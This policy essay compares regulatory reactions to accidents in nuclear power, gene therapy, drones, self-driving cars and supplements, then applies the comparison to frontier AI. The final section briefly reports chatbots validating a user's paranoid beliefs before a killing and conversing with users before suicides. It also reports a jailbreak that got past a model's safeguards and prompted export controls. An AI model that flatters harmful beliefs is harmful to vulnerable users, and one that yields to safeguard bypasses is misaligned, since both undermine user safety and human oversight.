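A licensing halt alone doesn't seem to have been enough to stop reactor orders. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, held up major licensing decisions for 17 months, until May 1972, in a dispute over environmental reviews that began with the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* calls the episode a "regulatory nightmare", but utilities ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and a record 42 in 1973.

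The electricity market changed after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities had planned for demand to keep growing by about 7 per cent a year, but growth roughly halved. Davis (2018), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 4*, gives the example of a plant at Satsop, Washington, which its owners never completed. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* calls the accident a major setback, but attributes the lack of construction starts between 1977 and 2013 largely to gas looking cheaper and to the delays of the 1970s and 1980s. The association represents the industry, so it has little reason to play down the harm regulators did.

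### Costs rose before and after 1979

Reactors were also getting more expensive well before the accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites an official report from March 1968 that put the increase over the previous year at 15 to 20 per cent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, looked at the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 onwards and finished before Three Mile Island, and found that construction costs rose by 190 per cent over that period.

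Costs then rose further. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke cites overnight costs of roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the accident. Overnight costs exclude interest during construction. Construction time grew from 40–60 months to 150–200 months, though it had already lengthened for many plants by the late 1970s.

Regulation's share of the increase is difficult to determine. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, even within each of the four main standard designs, where repetition should have made plants cheaper. For one design, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 per cent of the cost increase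 between 1976 and 1987.

In 1988, federal cost analysts cited several causes for this: a growing number of safety rules, design changes to meet them, rework of finished construction, and low morale. Regulation was clearly part of the problem, but not all of it was a response to the accident. The period studied starts three years earlier and includes rules that followed the Browns Ferry fire. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that the cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase.

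The accident looks more damaging when interest is counted. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that overnight costs leave it out. A utility that had borrowed billions at the rates of the early 1980s lost money every month its plant stood unfinished, so delays for review and redesign could cost it far more than the refits themselves. The accident and the reaction to it probably helped kill some projects that were already in trouble and made utilities less likely to start ordering again when the economy improved.

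### France kept building

France decided in 1974 to build a large fleet of reactors based on an American design, and kept building after 1979. Pielke reports that construction times for France's 900-megawatt series stayed remarkably consistent through the late 1970s and early 1980s. Dalton (2025) reports in *US Continues To Operate Largest Fleet Of Commercial Nuclear Plants In World* that France had 57 reactors by 2024. The United States had 94, but for a population about five times as large.

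*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, compares 349 reactors in seven countries and finds that after the accident, costs rose much less steeply elsewhere than in the United States. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip favor nuclear power, and Koomey and colleagues accuse them of ignoring problems with the French data. But the difference in the number of reactors built doesn't depend on cost data.

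The technology was therefore ready, unlike gene therapy's vectors in 1999. But France and the United States differed in more than regulation. France had little coal, oil or gas of its own, and one state-owned utility ordered near-identical plants from one manufacturer. American utilities were dozens of separate companies, with varied designs and cheaper alternatives. American orders had also collapsed by 1975, before the accident, while French orders had not. France later lost its advantage. Its most recent reactor, Flamanville 3, was 12 years late when it began supplying electricity in 2024.

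Japan after 2011 is a better example of a harmful reaction to a nuclear accident. A tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and most of the country's other reactors then stood idle for years. *The Invisible Graveyard* cites an estimate that the resulting rise in energy costs led to 1,280 deaths. Because those reactors already existed, estimating the harm doesn't require guessing whether utilities would have built them. Officials had good reason to check every plant, but keeping most of them closed for so long is harder to justify.

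### The industry's own inspectors

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, partly because an accident at one badly run plant had threatened them all. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches the operators at work, examines maintenance and training, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

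INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, but it can apply pressure in other ways. It keeps its ratings from the public but shares them among the companies' chief executives, who don't want to rank last among their peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The NRC can also act when a company ignores INPO. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left.

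The best available measure of performance over the whole period is the capacity factor, the share of a reactor's maximum output that it produces.

| Year | 1978 | 1980 | 1983 | 1987 | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average capacity factor (%) | 64.5 | 56.3 | 54.4 | 57.4 | 66.0 | 77.4 | 88.1 |

The improvement was very large, but it came late. Eight years after INPO's founding, plants were still performing worse than before the accident, presumably in part because refits kept them closed. In 1985 regulatory problems shut all five of the Tennessee Valley Authority's working reactors, and none restarted until 1988. INPO was one of several causes of the later gains. Companies closed 13 reactors between 1989 and 1998, which probably raised the average, and the deregulation of electricity markets gave owners more reason to run plants well.

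A high capacity factor doesn't prove that a plant is safe, but unplanned automatic shutdowns also fell, from several a year at a typical reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, since it inspected operators' habits, which had failed at Three Mile Island. But the NRC was tightening its own inspections at the same time, and no American plants were outside INPO to serve as a comparison.

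None of this led to new reactor orders. Nuclear output still roughly tripled, from 255 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to 754 billion in 2000, as utilities finished the reactors they had started and ran them better. INPO made existing plants more reliable and profitable, but it couldn't make new ones cheap enough to build.

### The revival

The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Its owner, Constellation, announced in September 2024 that it would reopen the plant as the Crane Clean Energy Center. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that Constellation has a $1 billion federal loan and expects to supply 835 megawatts from 2027. The company still needed several licence approvals in September. Companies are also trying to restart the Palisades plant in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa.

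According to the Associated Press article *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), the three plants being revived closed early largely because their electricity was too expensive, but technology companies will now pay extra for it to run data centres. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, says the owners are not spending enough on safety. At Palisades, workers paused fuel loading in August 2026 after a fuel assembly tilted.

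Demand for electricity came back before the rules changed. President Trump signed several orders on nuclear power on 23 May 2025, eight months after Constellation's announcement. One of them, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. It also requires the agency to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation are harmful, and sets a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

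The executive order says only two reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and it blames the NRC's aversion to risk. It does not mention Three Mile Island. The NRC could hardly have licensed reactors that nobody wanted to build, and companies ordered none from 1979 to 2003. But strict rules may also have discouraged companies from applying, which the number of reactors ordered would not show.

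The NRC has moved quickly since. It approved the country's first small modular reactor, in Tennessee, after a 14-month review (NRC, 2026). In November it approved four gas-cooled reactors in Texas, its third construction permit for an advanced design that year (Newsroom America, *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*, 2026). Days later it narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to new and significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). These changes are hard to reconcile with a strict regulatory ratchet, in which rules only tighten, though the rules took more than four decades to loosen this much.

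Faster permits won't necessarily make reactors affordable. The two reactors that opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were supposed to cost $14 billion, but by 2020 the estimate was $25 billion and still rising. The owners of another pair, in South Carolina, had permits but abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

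## Did self-regulation or advance rules soften the reaction?

American utilities founded INPO, their private inspectorate, about nine months after Three Mile Island, too late to soften the reaction to that accident. Claims that good behaviour protects an industry usually refer to behaviour before anything goes wrong. Economists have a model of how that protection could work, but the model also gives reasons to expect it to fail after a death.

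### How voluntary safety can keep a law away

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that people will campaign for a safety law only if they would gain more from it than it costs to organise, hire lobbyists and keep legislators interested. Firms can therefore prevent a campaign by adopting some safety measures themselves. These measures can fall short of what the law would require, as long as the public's remaining gain from a law is smaller than the cost of campaigning for it.

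Here the firms deter their opponents by making them better off, since people who already have most of what they want are less likely to start a fight. This is an unusual form of deterrence, because an established firm normally keeps competitors out of its market by making entry unprofitable.

In a hypothetical industry, a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public and would cost the firms $80 million. Campaigning for the law would cost the public $40 million and, for simplicity, always succeeds. If the firms do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up $60 million better off. If the firms instead adopt measures that cost them $30 million and are worth $60 million to the public, a law would add only $40 million in benefits. That is exactly what the campaign costs, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning. The public is $60 million better off whether or not the firms act first,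 but the firms save $50 million by doing so.

Maxwell and colleagues also looked for the effect in real firms, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Firms cut their toxic releases as membership grew. That fits the model, but members are also customers, employees and neighbours, and firms may have been responding to them rather than to the threat of regulation.

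What the model implies about a first death is an inference from it, not one of its published results. A death can convince people that a product is more dangerous than they had thought, which makes any protection against it look more valuable. It also makes campaigning cheaper, because journalists provide free publicity and legislators start returning calls. Suppose the death doubles the value that people put on safety and halves the cost of a campaign:

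| $ million | Before the death | After the death |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the law to the public | 100 | 200 |
| Value of the voluntary measures | 60 | 120 |
| What the law would add | 40 | 80 |
| Cost of a campaign | 40 | 20 |

The voluntary measures haven't changed, but a law is now worth campaigning for. To prevent a campaign, the firms would need measures worth $180 million, or 90 per cent of the law's protection instead of 60 per cent. Even that may be too low, because the example assumes that people trust the voluntary measures as much as they did before the death those measures failed to prevent. Firms that had done more than the minimum would have some margin, but in this model they have no reason to pay for one unless they expect an accident.

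The model fits laws better than halts. The FDA put the Pennsylvania gene therapy trial on hold, and California's DMV suspended Cruise, under powers they already had, so nobody needed to campaign for a new law. Voluntary safety measures could soften such a halt only by changing what officials believed about the firm.

Firms also find it hard to act together. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the expense to the others. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models government rules, self-regulation and boycotts together and finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

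Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, gives a less flattering explanation for programmes in which a government offers firms publicity and modest help in return for meeting environmental goals. These programmes may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition rules out something stronger, such as a tax. If so, that opposition explains both the weak programme and the missing law, and the programme does not forestall the law. Ephedra fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the forestalling model, since the 1994 law did more than the trade bodies' voluntary limits to keep the pills on sale.

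### Do voluntary programmes reduce the demand for rules?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, government officials and activists reached with help from Audubon, a bird conservation society. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules. The result for officials is the most relevant here because they decide on halts without asking voters.

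The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, and few industries in this comparison came close. Most self-driving developers hadn't sent the government a voluntary safety assessment when the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash, and nobody seems to have checked how many ephedra sellers followed the trade bodies' limits. INPO did include every company running a commercial reactor, but only after the accident.

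Voluntary action can also increase the demand for rules. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of politically divisive corporate changes, such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. Announcing such a change could raise support for a law requiring it, perhaps because the announcement led people to see a problem that needed a law. The effect depended on people's politics. In contrast, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), a study conducted around a Swiss national referendum, found that voluntary action can lower the demand for rules.

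Voluntary programmes probably do reduce the demand for rules when they cover a whole industry and the public hasn't made up its mind. But these studies are about environmental and social practices, not decisions about a product that had just killed someone. The forestalling model suggests that the effect would be weakest right after such a death.

### Do the programmes make firms safer?

Self-regulation that reassures people without reducing the danger only postpones the reaction. The best evidence on whether self-regulation reduces danger comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to join. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable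 opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Firms graded their own progress. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

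King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that American factories must report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The firms that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms to begin with. After 1990, nonmembers reduced their emissions faster than before, but members did not. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, they found no significant effect in either direction, but few firms joined or left in those years, so that test was weak. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully.

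Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that firms choose whether to join. If the firms that find pollution hardest to cut join to get help, the programme will look worse than it is. To avoid this bias, they used local pressure on each firm's other plants. If pressure on a factory in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more likely to join, Dow's factory in Louisiana becomes a member for a reason unrelated to its own pollution. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they still found no reduction in pollution. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants polluted 7 to 9 per cent more than comparable plants, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's usual progress in cutting pollution.

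Responsible Care looks better on accidents, which matter more here than routine pollution. Over the same years, membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent, according to an estimate based on the regulatory pressure over pollution that pushed firms to join. Matching members with similar non-members gives a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The larger estimate is reliable only if that pressure didn't affect accidents in any other way, and a firm under pressure over pollution might well become more careful in general. But both methods find fewer accidents, which suggests the programme was more than public relations.

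King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with INPO, which could take its complaints to the government. INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. King later argued in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need an outside threat, from campaigners or government, and clear, impartial checks, often by third parties. Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Because accidents are rare, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, outside auditors may add little without a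 regulator behind them.

### The episodes side by side

| Episode | Rules before | Trigger | Scope and length of halt | Recovery | Later undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1979 | Federal permits to build and run each reactor | Partial meltdown, no known deaths | New operating licences, about a year; reactors of the same make, for modifications | No new orders for over 25 years; output tripled by 2000 | Slow licensing, from 2025 |
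| L-tryptophan, 1989 | No approval before sale; FDA's powers in dispute | Contaminated batches, at least 38 deaths | Every over-the-counter brand; limits on sales until 2001 | Back on sale in more than 800 products | Limits on sales and most on imports |
| Gene therapy, 1999 | FDA permission for each trial; NIH guidelines | Jesse Gelsinger's death | One institute, permanently; two similar company trials | New trials passed the old record in 2008; first US approvals in 2017 | NIH reviews of individual trials, 2019 |
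| Gene therapy, 2003 | As in 1999 | Leukaemia-like illness in two treated children | One technique, about three months | As for 1999 | The hold, eased in April 2003 |
| Commercial drones, 2007 | Voluntary guidance for hobbyists only | None | All business flights without FAA approval, until 2016 | 59,000 certified pilots a year after the general rule | Case-by-case approval, 2016 |
| Uber, 2018 | No state permit; voluntary federal guidance | Elaine Herzberg's death | One firm, nine months | Industry's test miles in California quadrupled that year | Nothing |
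| Ephedra, 2003–04 | No approval before sale; trade bodies' limits | Steve Bechler's death | One ingredient, permanently | Ephedra never; supplement sales kept growing | Nothing |
| Cruise, 2023 | State permits; federal crash reports | Pedestrian dragged, survived | One firm's driverless cars, no end date | Cruise never; Waymo kept growing | Nothing |
| Elevidys, 2025 | FDA approval | Three deaths among Sarepta's patients | One product, under a week for patients who can walk | Sales still declining in 2026 | The pause, except for patients who can't walk |

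No government stopped a whole industry because of one death. The widest halt, the FAA's restriction on commercial drones, did not follow an accident. Most other halts covered a firm, a product or a technique, whether the rules were strict or loose.

The table also shows little sign that advance rules softened the reaction for the firm involved. Penn and Cruise both worked under permit systems, and both lost their programmes. Uber worked under almost no rules and was testing again within a year. Officials can suspend a permit the same day, without waiting for a legislature. Permits may help the other firms, because they let officials act against one company without writing a rule for all of them. But Arizona also stopped only Uber, with just a letter from its governor.

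Model aircraft are the best example of self-regulation working as its supporters hope. Congress had protected hobbyists who followed a national club's guidelines, and the rules didn't change after a model helicopter killed Roman Pirozek in 2013. But he was flying it himself at a site meant for it, so officials might have left the hobby alone anyway. The guidelines also didn't affect people who bought a drone and never joined a club.

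### Three comparisons

Uber fared better than Cruise, even though Uber's car had killed someone. This is the opposite of what we would expect if preparation softened reactions, since Uber had no safety division and needed no state permit, while Cruise held the permits that California required.

California's permits and Cruise's incomplete account of the crash explain much of this, but the two firms also differed in other ways. Uber was only testing, so it lost no fares when it paused, whereas Cruise had to stop a paid service. General Motors, Cruise's parent company, made the final decision to give up, and a more patient owner might have waited for the DMV.

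The gene therapy episodes of 1999 and 2025 make a better comparison, because the same agency handled both and the scope of its response was similar. Better advance rules probably don't explain why the 2025 halt was much shorter, since the FDA already controlled every trial in 1999. But the FDA can't force a licensed product off the market as quickly as it can stop a trial, which gave Sarepta bargaining power that Penn lacked.

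The drone and supplement industries had nearly opposite histories. The FAA's early restriction held the drone industry back, while the supplement industry grew quickly under looser rules and kept selling ephedra. A business looking only at revenue would prefer the supplement industry's history. But a soft reaction can be a misleading measure of success, since the product treated most softly in the table is one that officials should probably have removed sooner.

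Politics may explain the contrast better than risk does. By 1992, supplements had millions of loyal customers, who sent Congress a huge number of letters. Commercial drones had almost no customers in 2007, so few people objected to the FAA's policy. Advance rules are easiest to impose on an industry before it has users to defend it, but those rules are also the most likely to be wrong because officials have so little experience with the industry.

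### Other explanations

Four features of the episodes, none of them earlier preparation, could explain which industries recovered. The table leaves out episodes in which officials acted against a technique or had no accident to respond to.

| Episode | One firm to blame? | Quick fix? | Users campaigned? | Firm hid information? | Activity resumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn, 1999 | Yes | No | No | Yes, according to investigators | No |
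| Uber, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | No such finding | After nine months |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Elevidys, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly not | Within a week, for most |
| Ephedra, 2003–04 | No | No | Some did | One large seller did | No |

Having one firm to blame affects which companies face restrictions more than how strict the restrictions are. It let other self-driving car developers stay on the road after the Tempe crash, and it let supplement makers treat the tryptophan deaths as one manufacturer's mistake. After Three Mile Island, investigators blamed poor training and weak oversight, which other plants might share, and the new rules covered all plants. In each case, officials mostly based the scope of the response on what they thought the cause was, as competent regulators should. The industry's earlier behaviour therefore explains little about the scope.

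A quick fix seems to help an industry recover, but it isn't enough. Uber's engineers made their main changes in months, and the cars returned to the road. Cruise also had a software update ready within weeks, but the company didn't survive. Nobody had a fix for the immune reaction that killed Gelsinger or for ephedra's effect on the heart. With Elevidys, the FDA could exclude the patients at greatest risk, which served the same purpose as a fix. The 2003 hold on retroviral trials was an exception, because the FDA eased it before anyone had made the vectors safe. The FDA's advisers knew that the children in those trials had few good alternatives.

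Users may explain why some products came back and others didn't. Families of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy campaigned for Elevidys and got it back quickly. Ephedra had far more users, but they could switch to another stimulant, and its sellers had largely stopped defending it. How badly people need a product seems to matter more than how many people use it. Uber's test cars are an exception, since they returned without having any users.

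### Hiding information

The outcomes best fit whether the organisation hid information. Penn's researchers hadn't promptly told the FDA about liver reactions that should have stopped their trial, and Cruise left the dragging of the pedestrian out of its written reports. Neither got its programme back. The NTSB found many faults at Uber but didn't accuse the company of hiding how the crash happened, and Sarepta announced the first two deaths itself.

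Apart from any wish to punish, officials have a good reason to react more strongly to a firm that hides information. They have to estimate how likely the next accident is, and most of the data comes from the firm. If it has left out the worst fact, they can trust the rest less, and a longer halt is a sensible response to the uncertainty. Hiding information can also be an offence in itself, and is often easier to prove than recklessness. Cruise paid a criminal fine over a report about a woman who survived, even though a prosecutor had found no basis for charging Uber over a death.

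Metabolife, the ephedra seller, is an exception because hiding information worked for several years. The FDA withdrew its proposed dose limits for lack of evidence while the company was withholding its complaint files, and the eventual ban covered every seller, whether or not it had hidden anything. Disclosing the files might not have changed much, since they were so poorly documented. But a firm with no duty to report and no permit to lose had little to fear from keeping quiet. Penn and Cruise had a duty to report and a permit to lose, so the penalty for hiding information seems to depend on advance rules that require firms to disclose it.

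Gene therapy researchers in 1999 are a second exception. They had failed to properly report most of their serious adverse events to the NIH, but the agencies increased monitoring instead of shutting down their trials. Few researchers seem to have hidden events on purpose, since many had told the FDA. Officials may also find it impractical to punish a failing that a whole field shares.

The pattern is weaker than it looks for two reasons. Investigators search hardest after the worst incidents, so which firms are known to have hidden something depends partly on where officials looked. Sarepta is also an imperfect example of openness. The third death became public only in July 2025, the same month the FDA asked it to stop all shipments, so either the death or the late disclosure could have prompted the request.

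### What so few cases cannot show

Penn and Cruise, which hid information, never resumed, while Uber and Elevidys, which did not, came back. An irrelevant factor that happened to be present in two of the four cases would match the outcomes perfectly one time in six. Someone who tried four such factors, unrelated to each other, would have a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one perfect match. The pattern is therefore worth taking seriously mainly because there is a plausible reason for it.

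Rules and safety programmes were also not assigned to industries at random. Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes have emerged in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe. Those industries would probably face harsher reactions than others whatever they did, which would make self-regulation look less effective than it is. Comparing firms inside and outside Responsible Care raises the same problem, because the dirtier firms joined.

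Among self-driving companies the bias probably runs the other way. Waymo kept its permits and expanded while Cruise collapsed, but Waymo's caution may not be the reason. It also had a very rich parent and, even in 2018, much more reliable cars than Uber's. A company with better technology has fewer accidents to explain, and one with patient investors can go slowly. Either advantage could explain both Waymo's caution and its friendly treatment by regulators. The chemical studies could partly adjust for such differences because they covered thousands of plants, some of which became members for reasons unrelated to their own records, but nobody has comparable data on halts.

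## What the cases suggest for frontier AI

In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *The case for targeted regulation*. The company urged governments to act within eighteen months on the worst risks of frontier AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It warned that waiting might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress and prevented little harm. By April 2026, when the eighteen months ended, California and New York had passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress had not. Two months later, a letter from a federal department led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

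### The case for early rules

Anthropic modelled its proposal on a policy it had followed since September 2023, under which it tests its models for dangerous abilities and adds stronger safeguards when a model crosses a set threshold. It wanted the law to make other developers publish such policies along with their test results, give officials some way to check them, and encourage policies strong enough to prevent a catastrophe. It also wanted simple rules, because it feared that pointless requirements would discredit useful ones. The company had an interest in this, since a law based on its own practice would cost it less than it would cost its competitors.

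Anthropic's argument depends on officials writing bad rules in the panic after a disaster, and other industries offer little evidence of that. After Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg, NHTSA took three years to require crash reports. The FDA banned ephedra seven years after first proposing to regulate it. When officials did act within days, they mostly used powers they already had. The 1938 drug law supports the argument better, because its drafters had done most of their work before the deaths that led Congress to pass it. That is a reason to draft AI rules now, even if Congress won't pass them until something goes wrong.

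Rules written too early can overlook the real dangers, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created useless paperwork without addressing them. Anthropic therefore backed laws that only required disclosure. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules. He wants outside experts to test models above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

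Amodei compares this to the way the FAA certifies aircraft. The FAA is an awkward example because it held up commercial drones for nine years, partly by applying a system built for much larger aircraft to two-pound camera drones. The computing threshold should avoid that mistake by exempting small models. But it works only while dangerous abilities need a lot of computing power, and the amount needed for a given ability has been falling.

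### Delay, neglect or a lasting halt

*Counterpoint*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that governments should let AI developers go ahead by default and deal with most harms as they appear. Its main example is self-driving cars. It cites a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, in which a 5 per cent regulatory delay leads to 15,500 extra road deaths and a 25 per cent delay to 112,400.

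In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer apply the same reasoning to current AI bills. They count more than 278,000 deaths on American roads from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass its two self-driving bills. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how developers train, test and launch leading models.

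Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills would not have prevented all those deaths, but they would probably have prevented only a tiny share. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, preventing even 1 per cent of a year's 40,000 road deaths would take about 33 billion miles in cars that never killed anyone. That is more than 100 times the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by mid-2026. No federal law could have produced those cars in 2018, and Waymo has since given most of its rides in California, which regulates driverless cars more strictly than Arizona does.

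Delay did more harm with drones, because cheap ones already worked and businesses were waiting to use them. Frontier AI is closer to drones in this respect. The models work and people rely on them, so a halt would do harm from the first day.

Others doubt that a disaster would lead to any rules. The writer David Chapman has argued that COVID-19 killed millions of people without making governments take pandemics seriously, and that an AI disaster might go the same way. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a forum post, replies that people could blame and punish a technology company, unlike a virus. It predicts that a large enough disaster would nearly shut down AI research, and cites Three Mile Island as having done the same to new American reactors. But utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before that accident, so Japan, which kept most of its reactors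 idle for years after Fukushima, is a better precedent for a lasting halt.

Several people who replied to the post thought the outcome would depend on the details. One imagined a nuclear explosion that some experts blame on an AI and others on hackers, thieves or an accident, with the public losing interest before the evidence points to the AI. Others worried that Congress would accidentally ban useful safety work, or keep powerful chips from the public while the big laboratories carried on. One expected strong rules after a large disaster but not after a small one, and thought small ones were more likely. The response to deaths linked to chatbots has so far fitted that prediction.

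### Has AI already had its first fatal incident?

People have blamed chatbots for deaths since at least 2023, when a Belgian man died by suicide after weeks of exchanges with one called Eliza. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* (2023) quotes a Belgian official who called the death "a serious precedent". Eliza used GPT-J, an open model well behind the best of its time. The next case to draw wide attention was that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American who had talked at length to an invented character on the chatbot service Character.AI.

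Frontier AI probably had its first fatal incident in 2025, when many people began to blame ChatGPT for three deaths. The OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, and a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had validated his paranoid beliefs.

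Whether chatbots caused these deaths is much less certain. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, if a billion people used chatbots, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A list of cases therefore can't show how many people would have lived if they hadn't used a chatbot. The FDA had the same problem with ephedra, because people also have strokes without taking it.

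Chat records are much better evidence than the telephone notes Metabolife kept about its ephedra customers. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, found the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three of the boy's ChatGPT sessions. Records like these show what a chatbot wrote to someone, but not what would have happened if it had written something else.

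No regulator seems to have taken a chatbot off the market because of a death. Families have mostly gone to court. According to Fortune (2026), Google and Character.AI agreed in January to settle several suits, including the one over Setzer, without admitting liability. Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a mother has since sued OpenAI over her daughter's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June.

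The legislation so far is narrow. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine if they know those users are minors. People harmed by a violation can sue. In Congress, the GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors.

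AI's role in one far deadlier event is in dispute. During the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Claude. Newsweek reported in November that officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei has said that a human makes the final decision and that he doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played. On that evidence, AI was involved in the deaths, but nobody outside the military can say whether it caused them.

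The strictest reaction of the period followed no death.

| Event | Official reaction | Scope | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man's death, 2023 | An official's warning | No restriction | None |
| Deaths linked to Character.AI and ChatGPT | SB 243; lawsuits by nine states | Companion chatbots in California; OpenAI | Permanent law; lawsuits undecided |
| Minab strike, 2026 | Pentagon investigation | No known restriction on AI | Findings unpublished in late November |
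| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | Export controls | Two Anthropic models, in effect worldwide | 18 days |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model. It considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and offered it only to selected organisations that defend software. Fable 5 was for everyone else and had extra safeguards, including small AI systems that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got past some of those safeguards.

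According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

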